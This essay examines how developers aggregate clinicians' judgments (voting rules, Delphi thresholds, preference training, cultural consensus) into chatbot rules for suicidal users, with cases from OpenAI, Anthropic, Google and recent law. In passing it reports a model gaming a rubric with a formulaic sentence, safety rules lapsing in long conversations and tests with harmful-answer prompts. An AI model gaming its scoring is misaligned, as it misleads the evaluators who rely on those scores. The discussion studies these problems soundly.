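Suppose the 12 panellists work in a country with well-staffed crisis lines, and the other 18 work in countries where lines are scarce or callers fear the police. Choosing the most common answer would give everyone the first country's norm, because the other panellists split their votes. The Borda count and pairwise majority favour an option that most panellists prefer to the alternatives, even if few rank it first. But a ranking does not show how good an option is. The ten panellists who ranked referral to a professional second may think it is nearly useless where they live and only slightly better than a phone number.

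Pairwise majority does not always produce a winner. If one clinician ranks the options number, professional, listening; another ranks them professional, listening, number; and a third ranks them listening, number, professional, then every option loses to one of the others by two votes to one.

The Borda count always gives each option a total, but that total depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose the researchers add a second version of listening, and all 30 panellists rank it just below the original. First place is now worth three points, and referral to a professional ties with the original version of listening at 58. If the researchers add a third version just below the second, the original wins by 88 points to 78, even though no panellist has changed their mind and referral still beats listening by 20 votes to 10 in a direct comparison. Researchers could therefore tilt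 the result unintentionally if their literature offers many ways to listen but only one way to make a referral.

How a questionnaire divides statements can also affect the result. When Jorm and colleagues compared suicide first aid studies, they found that some two-sentence statements were a single item in one country's questionnaire and two items in another's. If the two halves had similar support, the researchers averaged the percentages and compared the average with support for the whole statement. If 80 percent of a panel endorses each half, the average is 80 percent, but the share that endorses both could be anywhere from 60 to 80 percent.

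### Weighting regions

International panels have to decide how much weight to give each member's vote. Suppose a panel of 60 members from one region and 20 from another rates the statement "Offer to help the user involve a family member". In the first group, 36 members (60 percent) endorse it, and in the second, 19 (95 percent) do.

| Rule | Support | Passes at 70%? | Passes at 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|
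| Count all 80 panellists together | 68.75% | No | No |
| Give each region equal weight | 77.5% | Yes | No |
| Weight by users, if three quarters live in the smaller panel's region | 86.25% | Yes | Yes |
| Require the threshold in every region | 60% and 95% | No | No |

Counting everyone together favours the region that supplied more panellists, often the one where the researchers work and have contacts. The statement falls one vote short of 70 percent, so the outcome may depend on which invited experts happened to reply. With equal weighting, each panellist from the smaller group counts three times as much as one from the larger group. This protects small regions but makes the result depend heavily on whether those 20 people are typical of their region.

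Weighting judgments by the number of users in each region favours populous regions. A developer could justify this because the chatbot's replies affect those users, but the same reasoning would justify letting a large country decide how a chatbot speaks to people in a small one. The developer would also have to know where its distressed users live, and their distribution may differ from that of its users overall.

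If every region has to reach the threshold, each can veto a statement, which favours the region that likes it least. Leaving out the statement on family has consequences, although it may seem cautious because nobody receives advice that their own experts rejected. The chatbot will still reply, probably following habits it learned from mostly English text. A user in the region where 95 percent of experts wanted to involve the family would then get a reply that suits the other region better.

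### "Depends" answers and dropouts

Suppose that of the 24 panellists in the larger region who did not endorse the statement on family, 18 answered "depends" and 6 opposed it. Jorm and colleagues counted "don't know/depends" as not endorsing. By that rule, endorsement is 36 of 60, or 60 percent. If those answers are left out, it is 36 of 42, or 86 percent, and the statement meets the 80 percent threshold in both regions.

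The usual way of counting favours cultures and professions where people readily give unconditional advice. The Japanese researchers lowered their threshold for this reason. But dropping the "depends" answers would also drop any condition the 18 panellists had in mind, so it is better to report those answers separately.

Agreement can rise when panellists drop out, even if no one changes their mind. Imagine that 32 of 50 panellists (64 percent) endorse a statement in the first round. Ten people then leave, eight of whom had not endorsed it. If everyone else repeats their first answer, support rises to 30 of 40, or 75 percent, and the statement passes a 70 percent threshold. People may be more likely to leave if they find the questionnaire's language or assumptions foreign, in which case the remaining panel will be culturally closer to the people who wrote it.

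A percentage published from the last round describes only the participants who remained. Researchers can check whether they differed from the full starting group by comparing the two groups' first-round answers.

### When a majority contradicts itself

Combining judgments becomes harder when the answer to one question follows from the answers to others. Suppose three clinicians considering the example message agree that the reply must begin with a crisis number if and only if the message is suicidal and replies to suicidal messages must begin with one.

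| Clinician | Is this message suicidal? | Do suicidal messages need a crisis number first? | Must this reply begin with a crisis number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each clinician's judgments are consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion. Legal scholars had noticed the same pattern in courts, where judges must decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is therefore liable. List and Pettit (2002) showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that this "discursive dilemma" can arise whenever a group forms opinions on connected questions.

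The reply begins with the number if the group votes on the premises and accepts whatever follows, but not if it votes only on the conclusion. Chatbot developers use something close to both methods. Panels that rate general statements are voting on premises, while clinicians who score actual replies are voting on conclusions. If a developer takes its behaviour specification from the panel and its training scores from the clinicians, the model could get low scores for following the specification, even if the same people did both jobs and never contradicted themselves.

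List and Pettit proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered procedures that accept any combination of consistent individual opinions, give each person equal weight, and treat all propositions alike. No such procedure can guarantee that the group will answer every question, avoid contradictions, and accept everything that follows from its judgments. The result applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, their conjunction, and the negation of that conjunction.

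A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of these requirements, for example by treating some propositions as premises and deriving the rest. This suits a behaviour specification, which needs general rules, but two of the three clinicians would think the resulting reply was wrong. People can also disagree about what counts as a premise. Clinician B is sure that this reply should not begin with a number, and may treat that judgment as evidence against any general rule that says it should.

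Another way to avoid contradictions is to give one person, such as a clinical lead, the final say. The group might also discuss its differences until its members can be lined up, for instance from most to least cautious, so that, on any proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side and everyone who rejects it is on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority view then matches the view of the person in the middle on every proposition. Clinicians A, B and C cannot be lined up this way because each is alone on one of the three questions.

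Of the ways to avoid contradictory results, a high threshold is the closest to Delphi practice. If a panel votes on k connected propositions, a threshold above (k − 1)/k prevents contradictions. For example, if more than two thirds of the panel accepted each of three propositions that cannot all be true, fewer than a third would reject each one. The people who reject at least one would then make up less than the whole panel, so somebody would have to accept all three, which no consistent person would do.

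A threshold of 70 percent is therefore safe for three connected statements, and 80 percent is safe for four. With 100 connected statements, the threshold would have to exceed 99 percent. The guarantee also assumes that individuals are consistent, so it would not have prevented the conflict in the Chinese suicide first aid advice about asking permission to remove dangerous items. Most panellists must have endorsed both of the conflicting statements.

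High thresholds leave many questions open. None of the three questions in the table gets 80 percent support for either answer, so a developer would have no rule for any of them. If 80 percent of a larger panel accepted each of the two premises, as few as 60 percent might accept both. A developer who derived the conclusion from those premises could therefore adopt a rule that would have fallen short of 80 percent in a direct vote.

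### The hidden vote in preference training

Some developers don't calculate an average or count votes, but they still combine judgments when they train a model. In standard preference training, raters see two replies to the same message and choose the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives each reply a score. The usual formula for the probability that reply a beats reply b is

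P(a beats b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)),

where u is the score.

The formula treats the choices as if they came from a single, somewhat inconsistent rater. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when choices depend on hidden context, the reward model ranks replies by Borda count. Hidden context is anything that influences the raters but that the reward model does not receive, such as a rater's country, profession or clinical outlook. Under Borda count, one reply scores higher than another if and only if it wins a larger share of its comparisons overall.

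The best-fitting scores predict as many wins for each reply as it actually had, apart from a small correction that keeps scores from growing without limit. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the replies with the most wins get the highest scores. Among the 30 panellists above, the professional wins 63 percent of its comparisons, listening 47 percent and the crisis number 40 percent. Training would therefore favour suggesting a professional, although nobody at the company had chosen the Borda count.

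The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of replies drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any reply any score. In practice, developers have limited data and often compare replies the current model tends to produce. If most of these replies are versions of listening, the effect of adding similar options to the list could appear here too. Rajkumar and Agarwal linked preference learning to the Borda count in 2014 but did not consider hidden context.

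The Borda result matters most when a minority has much more at stake than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants whose users mostly come from wealthy families. Most users prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students, so the assistant learns to leave it out. This slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

Something similar could happen with a crisis number. Suppose it works for 80 of 100 users, who each gain 1 point of benefit from seeing it at once. The other 20 live where it doesn't work, and each loses 10 points. The reply with the number wins 80 percent of comparisons, but its average benefit is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. If the 20 lost only 1 point each, the average would be +0.6, but the comparison results would be the same. For this reason, as Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved, no method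 that uses only comparisons can always identify the reply with the highest average benefit.

Giving less weight to intense preferences is sometimes an advantage, since it stops a small group with extreme views from deciding how a chatbot behaves. Preference training also works well if raters disagree only because of random errors that affect all replies alike, because its ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. Careless errors by clinicians therefore do little harm if there are enough comparisons, but conflicts between their principles do not cancel out in the same way.

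Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters. They tested this on a public collection of comparisons in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The lower figure showed that raters were applying different standards, even though the training data didn't identify which standard each rater had used.

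They then judged each reply by the low end of its range of scores, which penalises a reply if some raters would probably consider it very bad. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model preferred the harmful reply 25.1 percent of the time. One version of the new method did so 13.4 percent of the time, though it was slightly less accurate in judging helpfulness (66.2 percent instead of 68.2). When the same version used average scores, it preferred the harmful reply 32.1 percent of the time, so the improvement came from using the low end.

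For messages about distress, a developer could use wide ranges to find replies that clinicians should discuss. Always choosing the reply whose range has the best low end would be riskier, since it could favour bland replies that no group of clinicians strongly dislikes.

### Testing whether a panel shares one norm

Before combining a panel's answers, a developer would want to know whether the panelists share a single norm. Anthropologists face a similar problem when they ask people about local beliefs without knowing the accepted answers or who knows them best. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) proposed estimating both from how people's answers agree with one another, an approach now called cultural consensus theory.

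The theory makes three assumptions. There is one set of culturally correct answers for everyone, people answer independently, and each person is equally likely to know the answer to every question. Romney and colleagues call that likelihood the person's cultural competence. People who don't know an answer guess. For yes-or-no questions without a bias towards either answer, the agreement between two people, corrected for guessing, is

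2 × (share of matching answers) − 1 = D₁ × D₂,

where D₁ and D₂ are their competences.

Three people are enough to calculate each person's competence. Suppose clinicians A and B match on 86 percent of questions, A and C on 77 percent, and B and C on 74 percent. The corrected figures are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. A's competence is the square root of 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48, which is 0.9, so B's is 0.8 and C's is 0.6. The answers of more competent people then count for more in calculating the most likely answer to each question.

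Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who had answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. The competences estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores. The method got every answer right except one, about the star of the film *Spartacus*, which most of the students got wrong. The researchers wrote that they could "never guard against such errors completely".

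To test whether a group shares one set of answers, researchers tabulate the agreement between every pair of people and look for patterns, called factors, that account for it. Each factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the agreement it explains. If there is one shared norm, the first factor's eigenvalue should be several times the second's, and everyone's score on the first factor, called their competence, should be positive. Mathews and Drake (2026), in *What makes partnerships work?*, give the usual criteria as an eigenvalue ratio above 3 to 1, few or no negative competences, and an average competence of at least 0.5.

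Beliefs about illness in a Guatemalan town show how the test can distinguish shared norms from apparent ones. When 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious, the first factor explained 69 percent of the variation and the next only 8 percent. When they sorted the same diseases by whether they needed "hot" or "cold" remedies, the figures were 23 and 20 percent, and 11 people were negatively related to the first factor. A researcher could still have taken a majority vote on the remedy for each disease, but the result would not have been a shared belief.

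The usual criteria can miss a minority with a norm of its own. Suppose everyone in the earlier panel of 60 people from one region and 20 from another has a competence of 0.8 in their own region's norm, and the two norms are unrelated. In this idealised case the eigenvalues are proportional to the group sizes, so their ratio is exactly 3 to 1. One more panellist from the larger region would raise it above the threshold. Measured against the larger region's norm, nobody has a negative competence and the average is about 0.6, so the panel would pass even though about a quarter of its members follow a different norm. If the corrected agreement between the regions were half of that within them, the ratio would be almost 5.

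The individual competences would reveal the problem, because all 20 people from the smaller region would score close to zero if the norms were unrelated. But a researcher who used those competences as weights would give the smaller region almost no say, whereas a simple vote would give it a quarter. Cultural consensus theory is therefore better for testing whether cultures have separate norms than for combining their answers. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) extends the theory to groups whose members hold several incompatible consensuses. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) offers an alternative to the eigenvalue ratio for judging how well the model fits a group's answers.

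Passing the test does not make a norm correct. In *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh* (2009), Sibley, Hruschka and colleagues asked 135 village women and traditional birth attendants 234 yes-or-no questions. Their answers passed the test, because the first factor was more than five times as large as the second and everyone was positively related to it. They agreed almost unanimously that excessive bleeding after birth needs an urgent response. But 82 percent also attributed it to malevolent spirits, and they thought the family should turn to a traditional healer in such cases. None of the 14 trained birth attendants in the study blamed spirits, so they would have looked less competent on this question by the group's standard.

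A chatbot that knew about the shared belief could talk to a family in terms they understood and still urge them to get to a hospital.

The theory applies to shared beliefs, not personal preferences, so it may not suit a clinical panel's vote on how much risk is acceptable. Delphi feedback breaks the assumption that people answer independently, so researchers should apply the test to the first round. Ratings on a scale require a less formal version of the model.

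Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used such a version to compare language models with people. They took survey answers from ten countries on 12 subjects and gave the same questions to ten models, with six prompts each. On religious values and corruption, the models' consensus mostly matched the human one, but the models agreed with one another more than people did. On happiness and well-being, the subject closest to distress, the two consensus answers matched on only 36 percent of questions in the less ethnically diverse countries and 44 percent in the more diverse ones.

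Pothugunta and Lalor warn that a high competence score means answers are close to the majority pattern, not that they reflect better cultural knowledge. They add that the method reveals little about individuals if everyone gives the same answers, and finds no consensus if answers are widely split. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are well behind current ones. Still, a developer who replaced a regional panel with models would need to check for wrong answers and for right answers that hide how much people disagree.

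### The case for simple rules

Simple rules for combining judgments have an advantage over the more sophisticated formulas a developer might look for, because outsiders can check them. A patient group that reads "55 of 80 panellists endorsed this statement, and 56 were needed" can see why the statement was rejected and object to the threshold or the choice of panellists. Few people could check a weighted factor analysis or a reward model in this way.

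Some simple rules are also hard to manipulate. In a single yes-or-no vote with a fixed threshold, a panellist who wants a statement to pass can never help it by voting no. The median offers similar protection when panellists want the result to be as close as possible to their own view. If five clinicians rate a statement 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, the clinician who gave it a 4 can raise the mean from 3.4 to 3.6 by exaggerating to 5, but the median stays at 3.

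The Borda count gives panellists more reason to misreport their rankings than pairwise majority does. Suppose three clinicians rank the options number, professional, listening, and two rank them professional, number, listening. The number wins by 8 points to 7. If the two falsely rank the number last, it falls to 6 points and the professional wins with 7. Under pairwise majority, the number would still win by three votes to two. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters in preference training have the same incentive to misreport, although a rater who sees only a few pairs may not know enough to act on it.

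Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any rule for choosing one winner from three or more options sometimes gives a voter a reason to misreport their preferences, unless a single person decides everything. Voters can also gain by misreporting their judgments when questions are connected. For example, if the three clinicians in the discursive dilemma vote on premises, clinician B can keep the crisis number out of the first line by claiming that the message is not suicidal.

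Even if the clinicians on a panel answer honestly, researchers can influence the result by choosing a rule after seeing the answers. In the example of the two regions, they could make the statement on family pass by weighting the regions equally, or fail by counting everyone together. Announcing the rule in advance prevents this. Publishing each region's ratings, with "depends" answers and dropouts listed separately, would also let others check whether a different reasonable rule would have changed what the chatbot tells people.

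## Turning agreed statements into rules a model follows

Panels in India, the Philippines and Sri Lanka agreed that a helper should ask directly about suicidal thoughts. This statement isn't yet a rule a model can follow, because it doesn't specify which messages call for the question, what the model should do with the answer, or when asking would be a mistake. The developer has to decide these things, and clinicians who endorsed the statement may disagree about them.

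### Writing the rule

A first draft might look like this.

| Part | Draft wording | What the panels left open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The user says they want to die, or suggests that others would be better off without them | Whether hints count as well as plain statements |
| Action | Show in one sentence what you understood, then ask whether they are having thoughts of suicide | What comes before the question |
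| Limits | Ask once, in plain words, without a string of further questions | How much questioning a frightened person will tolerate |
| Exceptions | The user has already answered, is clearly writing fiction, or is injured and needs an ambulance | What matters more than asking |
| Next step | One instruction each for "yes", "no" and no answer | Nearly everything |

The right trigger depends on the action it sets off. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05 percent of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of those messages and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Out of a million messages, it would catch 475 of the 500 with such signs and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct. That may be acceptable if the model responds to a flag only by asking a question,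 because a user flagged by mistake can say so. It would be unacceptable if every flag sent the police to someone's home. Panels usually rate triggers and actions as separate statements, so their votes don't show which combinations they would accept.

Example replies specify the action more precisely. OpenAI says its specification usually pairs an acceptable reply with an unacceptable one, often for a hard, borderline message. For this rule, the acceptable reply might end with "Are you having thoughts of ending your life?" and the unacceptable one with "You're not thinking of doing anything silly, are you?" Both ask about suicide, but the second makes it hard to answer yes.

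Clinicians can use policy prototyping to test a draft rule before anyone trains a model on it. They give the rule to a model as an instruction, send it test messages, read the replies and revise the wording. A clinician who endorsed "ask directly" may reconsider after seeing the model put the question to a particular person. This is much quicker than another survey round, but clinicians only find problems in the messages they think to test. A model trained on the rule may also apply it differently from one given it as an instruction.

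### What the chatbot cannot do

A chatbot's rule needs instructions that a panel advising friends could leave out, because a chatbot can't stay the night after a "yes", as a friend could, or stop the user from closing the window. After a "yes", the chatbot could ask whether the person is in danger right now and whether anyone is with them, which a friend in the room would already know. It could then tell the user how to reach a person, offer to keep talking, and help write a message to someone the user chooses. After a "no", it should not assume that the user is safe, because it can't hear hesitation. If the user ignores the question, it could ask once more in different words.

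Someone consulted for the Partnership on AI workshop suggested thinking of chatbots as gatekeepers, members of the public trained to ask about suicide and direct people to care. This role is more realistic than that of therapist, but Saltz and Leibowicz point out that "call 988" is not a safety plan.

The model also has to follow the rule late in a conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first and then, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its safety rules. A test with only opening messages would miss this failure.

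OpenAI has since tried to give the model some of the history that a clinician would have. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry serious warning signs from one conversation into later ones for a limited time. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note, how much earlier context to include and how long to use it. In internal multi-conversation tests, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39 percent, but OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so readers can't tell how many replies still failed. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a mistaken note could affect how the chatbot later treats someone.

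Other features involve people who can be physically present. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced that adults would be able to name a trusted contact, who is notified when the user may need support. The feature existed by September, but Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that someone in crisis might struggle to set it up. A month later, Chakarian (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that safeguards for teenagers had not alerted parents.

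### Rubrics, training and tests

To train a model on the rule, the developer turns it into a rubric. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, is a large public example with 5,000 health conversations, according to *HealthBench-Psych* (2026). Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the sum of the positive points. A rubric in this style for the example message might have five criteria.

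| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Asks directly about suicidal thoughts | 8 |
| Recognises the feeling of being a burden | 5 |
| Gives a crisis line or directory that works where the user lives | 5 |
| Mentions that the chest symptom may need a doctor | 2 |
| Tells the user to talk to the family | −6 |

A reply that asks the question and recognises the feeling, but sends the user to the family, gets 7 of 20 points, or 35 percent. A reply that never asks but meets the other three positive criteria gets 60 percent. If a clinician changed the weight for asking to 10 and the weight for sending the user to the family to −2, the first reply would score higher, with 59 percent against 55. Two clinicians who agree on all five criteria but weight them differently could therefore train chatbots that respond differently.

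HealthBench also has 34 broader criteria. OpenAI applied each one to a conversation only if most of the physicians who reviewed that conversation agreed that it fitted. This makes the test more trustworthy, since a model doesn't lose points for one doctor's unusual opinion. But it also leaves out the issues on which physicians were divided, where developers most need guidance.

In September 2026, OpenAI released a more specialised test, made with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and used broad criteria, while many users want help with everyday stress or a difficult relationship. Another new benchmark, *K-Bench* (2026), had a ten-person advisory panel that included people with lived experience. Clinicians independently rated simulated conversations, and the researchers combined the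 ratings into one consensus answer per conversation, which they used to calibrate an automated judge. Calibrating a judge only on consensus answers gives it no information about which conversations closely divided the clinicians.

A model trained on the rubric can earn the points for asking by adding the same sentence to its reply to every sad message. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested five models on 2,046 messages and found that they relied on formulaic replies and handled indirect signs of risk poorly. A good test of the rule would therefore include messages that should not trigger the question, along with indirect messages in several languages that should. It would also continue after the first reply to check how the chatbot responds to a "yes".

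### OpenAI's clinician network

OpenAI's October 2025 update is the best documented case of a company using clinicians to change a widely used chatbot. OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped with the update by writing ideal replies, analysing the model's replies, rating their safety or giving general advice. OpenAI mapped possible harms, began to measure them, reviewed its definitions with outside experts, changed the model and product, and measured again. It also wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to the features of sensitive conversations and to ideal and undesired model behaviour. These guides serve the same purpose as the draft rule above.

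Clinicians compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o on more than 1,800 replies. Separately, an automated grader checked the new model and the previous GPT-5 against the taxonomies.

| Topic | Replies rated by clinicians | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o | Automated compliance, previous and new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 677 | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 630 | 52% | 77% and 91% |
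| Emotional reliance on AI | 507 | 42% | 50% and 97% |

The clinicians' ratings are good evidence of improvement, but OpenAI gives only relative reductions. A 52 percent drop could mean that undesired replies fell from 50 percent to 24, or from 10 percent to about 5. The automated results look better. On psychosis and mania, they show failures falling from 73 to 8 percent, an 89 percent reduction, compared with 39 percent in the clinicians' ratings. The two comparisons used different older models, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the clinicians' figure is probably the better guide to quality, because an automated grader that checks replies against OpenAI's guides can't detect problems the guides don't cover. Clinicians also disagreed on roughly a quarter of verdicts, which matters less for an average over hundreds of replies than for any single reply.

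The published account describes ratings and advice but no Delphi process, and it mentions no feedback rounds or endorsement threshold. It also doesn't explain how OpenAI settled disagreements. It doesn't report how many participants came from each country, so readers can't tell whether clinicians in Colombo or São Paulo changed any rule. The figure of 60 countries can also overstate the group's diversity, because it counts every country where a participant has practiced, and one doctor may have practiced in several.

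OpenAI makes the final decision, so clinicians advise on the rules without having a vote. According to OpenAI, anyone at the company can propose changes to the specification, and a group from several departments approves them. OpenAI's staff found they could often reach real consensus after writing down the trade-offs precisely, which is an argument for showing clinicians full draft rules instead of short statements.

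### What Anthropic and Google publish

Anthropic reported in December 2025 that it trains its chatbot, Claude, using people's feedback and its own ideas about Claude's character, with advice from in-house experts. It had also begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which was bringing together clinicians, researchers and people with lived experience to give guidance. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately, by Anthropic's own standard, to 98.6 percent of single messages with clear risk. In longer conversations it did so 86 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the older Opus 4.1.

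Part of Claude's response comes from a system outside the model that scans the conversation and shows a banner with local helplines. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says the company would rather show the banner unnecessarily than miss someone who needs it. The banner can also lead to a tool, available in nine languages, for writing a safety plan.

In April 2026, Google announced changes to Gemini, including a one-touch connection to a crisis line that stays visible for the rest of the conversation (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026, *An update on our mental health work*). Jones Bell and Richardson write that Google developed its help module with clinical experts, but they don't say how many there were or what they disagreed about. Anthropic's account omits the same details. Guadalupe Hayes-Mota, a bioethicist quoted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Google Updates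 Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*, wants proof that developers use clinically validated guidelines.

### When clinicians still disagree

Developers have to release a chatbot even when clinicians can't agree on a rule, and the simplest solution is one cautious default for everyone. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had historically specified "a single ideal model behavior for all of our users". Under such a default, anyone who sent the example message might get a direct question and a crisis line. A developer can test one default thoroughly, and users know what to expect. However, what counts as cautious varies from place to place, and some users may be frightened by a hotline number that others find reassuring.

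The developer could instead keep a shared core and add local rules, much as Jorm and colleagues recommend for first aid guidelines. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) takes a similar approach to age, adding principles for users from 13 to 17. A regional version might have the chatbot ask everyone about suicidal thoughts but offer to involve a relative sooner in Sri Lanka than in Britain. Someone would have to decide whose views represent Sri Lanka. Even then, the writer of the example message could live there and have good reasons to avoid the family.

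Asking the user avoids that problem. After the question about suicide, the chatbot could ask, "What would happen if your family knew?" Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues held a two-day workshop with 13 Asian, Black and Hispanic or Latino young adults in the United States (*Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)*, 2026). The participants wanted chatbots to ask about things like ethnicity and household dynamics instead of making wrong assumptions, though they rarely discussed what this would mean for their privacy. They were designing for mental health support in general, and someone in immediate danger may have no patience for questions about background.

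Another option is to accept a range of replies. The developer would set a few requirements, such as asking about suicide within the first two replies and never pressing the user to contact the family, and give full marks to any reply that meets them. Each of the three clinicians from the first section could then recognise an acceptable reply. The objection is that this would be unfair, because two people who send the same message could get quite different help by chance. If one of them came to harm, the developer would struggle to explain why that person got that reply.

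Finally, the developer could train on the spread of clinicians' judgments instead of their average, for example with the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed. The model would learn that 60 percent of clinicians favour asking about suicide first and 40 percent don't. This keeps information that averaging loses, but it requires many ratings. If five randomly chosen clinicians rated a reply on which the profession was split 60 to 40, they would all agree about 9 percent of the time, and their ratings would not show the dispute. The developer would also have to decide how the model should use the spread. A model that imitated it would give four users in ten the reply that most clinicians opposed.

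These approaches work better in combination. Fixed limits can cover what clinicians agree is dangerous, local rules are needed where services differ, and the model should ask a question when it lacks facts about the user.

### Guessing who the user is

Developers applying local rules may be tempted to infer a user's culture from their language or name. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when users state their identity, which is much better information than such an inference. They took 1,307 social media posts about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or distress and made 16 versions of each, one with no added sentence and the others beginning with a sentence such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White". Six models answered every version.

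The writer's identity hardly affected whether models recognised suicide risk and gave crisis resources, but it did affect how they explained the distress. In one case, the writer had mentioned money worries, but the reply to the "immigrant" version replaced these with "your immigration status". Gemini-3.8-Flash attributed distress to a marginalised identity in 4.6 percent of replies in one collection and 8.7 percent in another, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 percent for majority identities. For immigrants, the figures were 14 and 34 percent. Yet across all the models, fewer than 3 percent of replies to immigrants offered a resource meant for immigrants.

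Nothing in the post showed the models that immigration status was the cause of the distress, although it may have been, as it is for some immigrants. The models' sympathetic tone could make a mistake harder to correct, and someone who has just been misunderstood may stop writing.

Goel and colleagues then gave the models a response protocol they developed with a clinician. Across the six models, the rate of blaming a marginalised identity fell from 1.9 to 0.3 percent in one collection and from 3.6 to 0.8 percent in the other. Crisis resources appeared in 93 to 100 percent of replies. The models also engaged less with identity in general, which could disappoint a user whose identity is part of the problem. The researchers suggest that a chatbot express uncertainty and invite the user to clarify.

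The study covered single replies to English posts and mostly American categories, so it doesn't show how often models guess a user's culture from a name, but guessing would add a second source of error. Suppose a chatbot identifies a user's culture correctly 80 percent of the time, and an assumption about family fits 60 percent of people in that culture. The guess and the assumption are then both right only 48 percent of the time. Location is a poor basis for deciding how someone feels about their mother, but it is safer to use for choosing a helpline, since the user can easily see that a number is for the wrong country.

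### What the law requires

Legislators have settled some of these questions before clinicians have agreed on them. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a notification that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. Operators must publish details of the protocol. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many referrals they made, using evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts.

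Anthropic has published a protocol of this kind, covering detection, referral by location and continuing support, although it doesn't mention the law. The Californian rule requires the referral but lets the developer decide the rest of the reply. It is also arguable whether the example message would trigger the rule, since the message never mentions suicide.

China's internet regulator went further in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services. If a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm, the provider would have to hand the conversation to a person and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The Chinese draft would supply the human helper that chatbots lack. But it could also alert relatives the user is afraid of, and people who know this may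 avoid saying that they are suicidal. It would also conflict with the shared first aid advice to involve the person in deciding who is told. Partnership on AI's list of unsolved problems for the industry includes legal requirements that contradict each other or lack evidence.

### A reply to the example message

With a banner, a developer can avoid part of the dispute about what comes first. The banner can show a local crisis line, as California requires once a user expresses suicidal thoughts, while the model's own words begin with the person:

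> You've been thinking too much, your chest burns at night, and you feel your family would be better off without you. I won't tell you to talk to them. Are you having thoughts of ending your life? If your chest hurts right now or it's hard to breathe, please call an ambulance.

This reply follows the draft rule, keeps the user's own phrase and doesn't guess where the user comes from. A clinician who worries that a hotline number feels dismissive could still object to the banner. Another might think that two urgent matters are too many for one message.

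If the user answers "no, I'm just so tired", the chatbot could ask what has been happening at home. If the user answers "yes", the chatbot has to find out whether the danger is immediate and help the user reach a person. The user has ruled out the family, so it could ask, "Is there anyone else you'd want with you tonight?"
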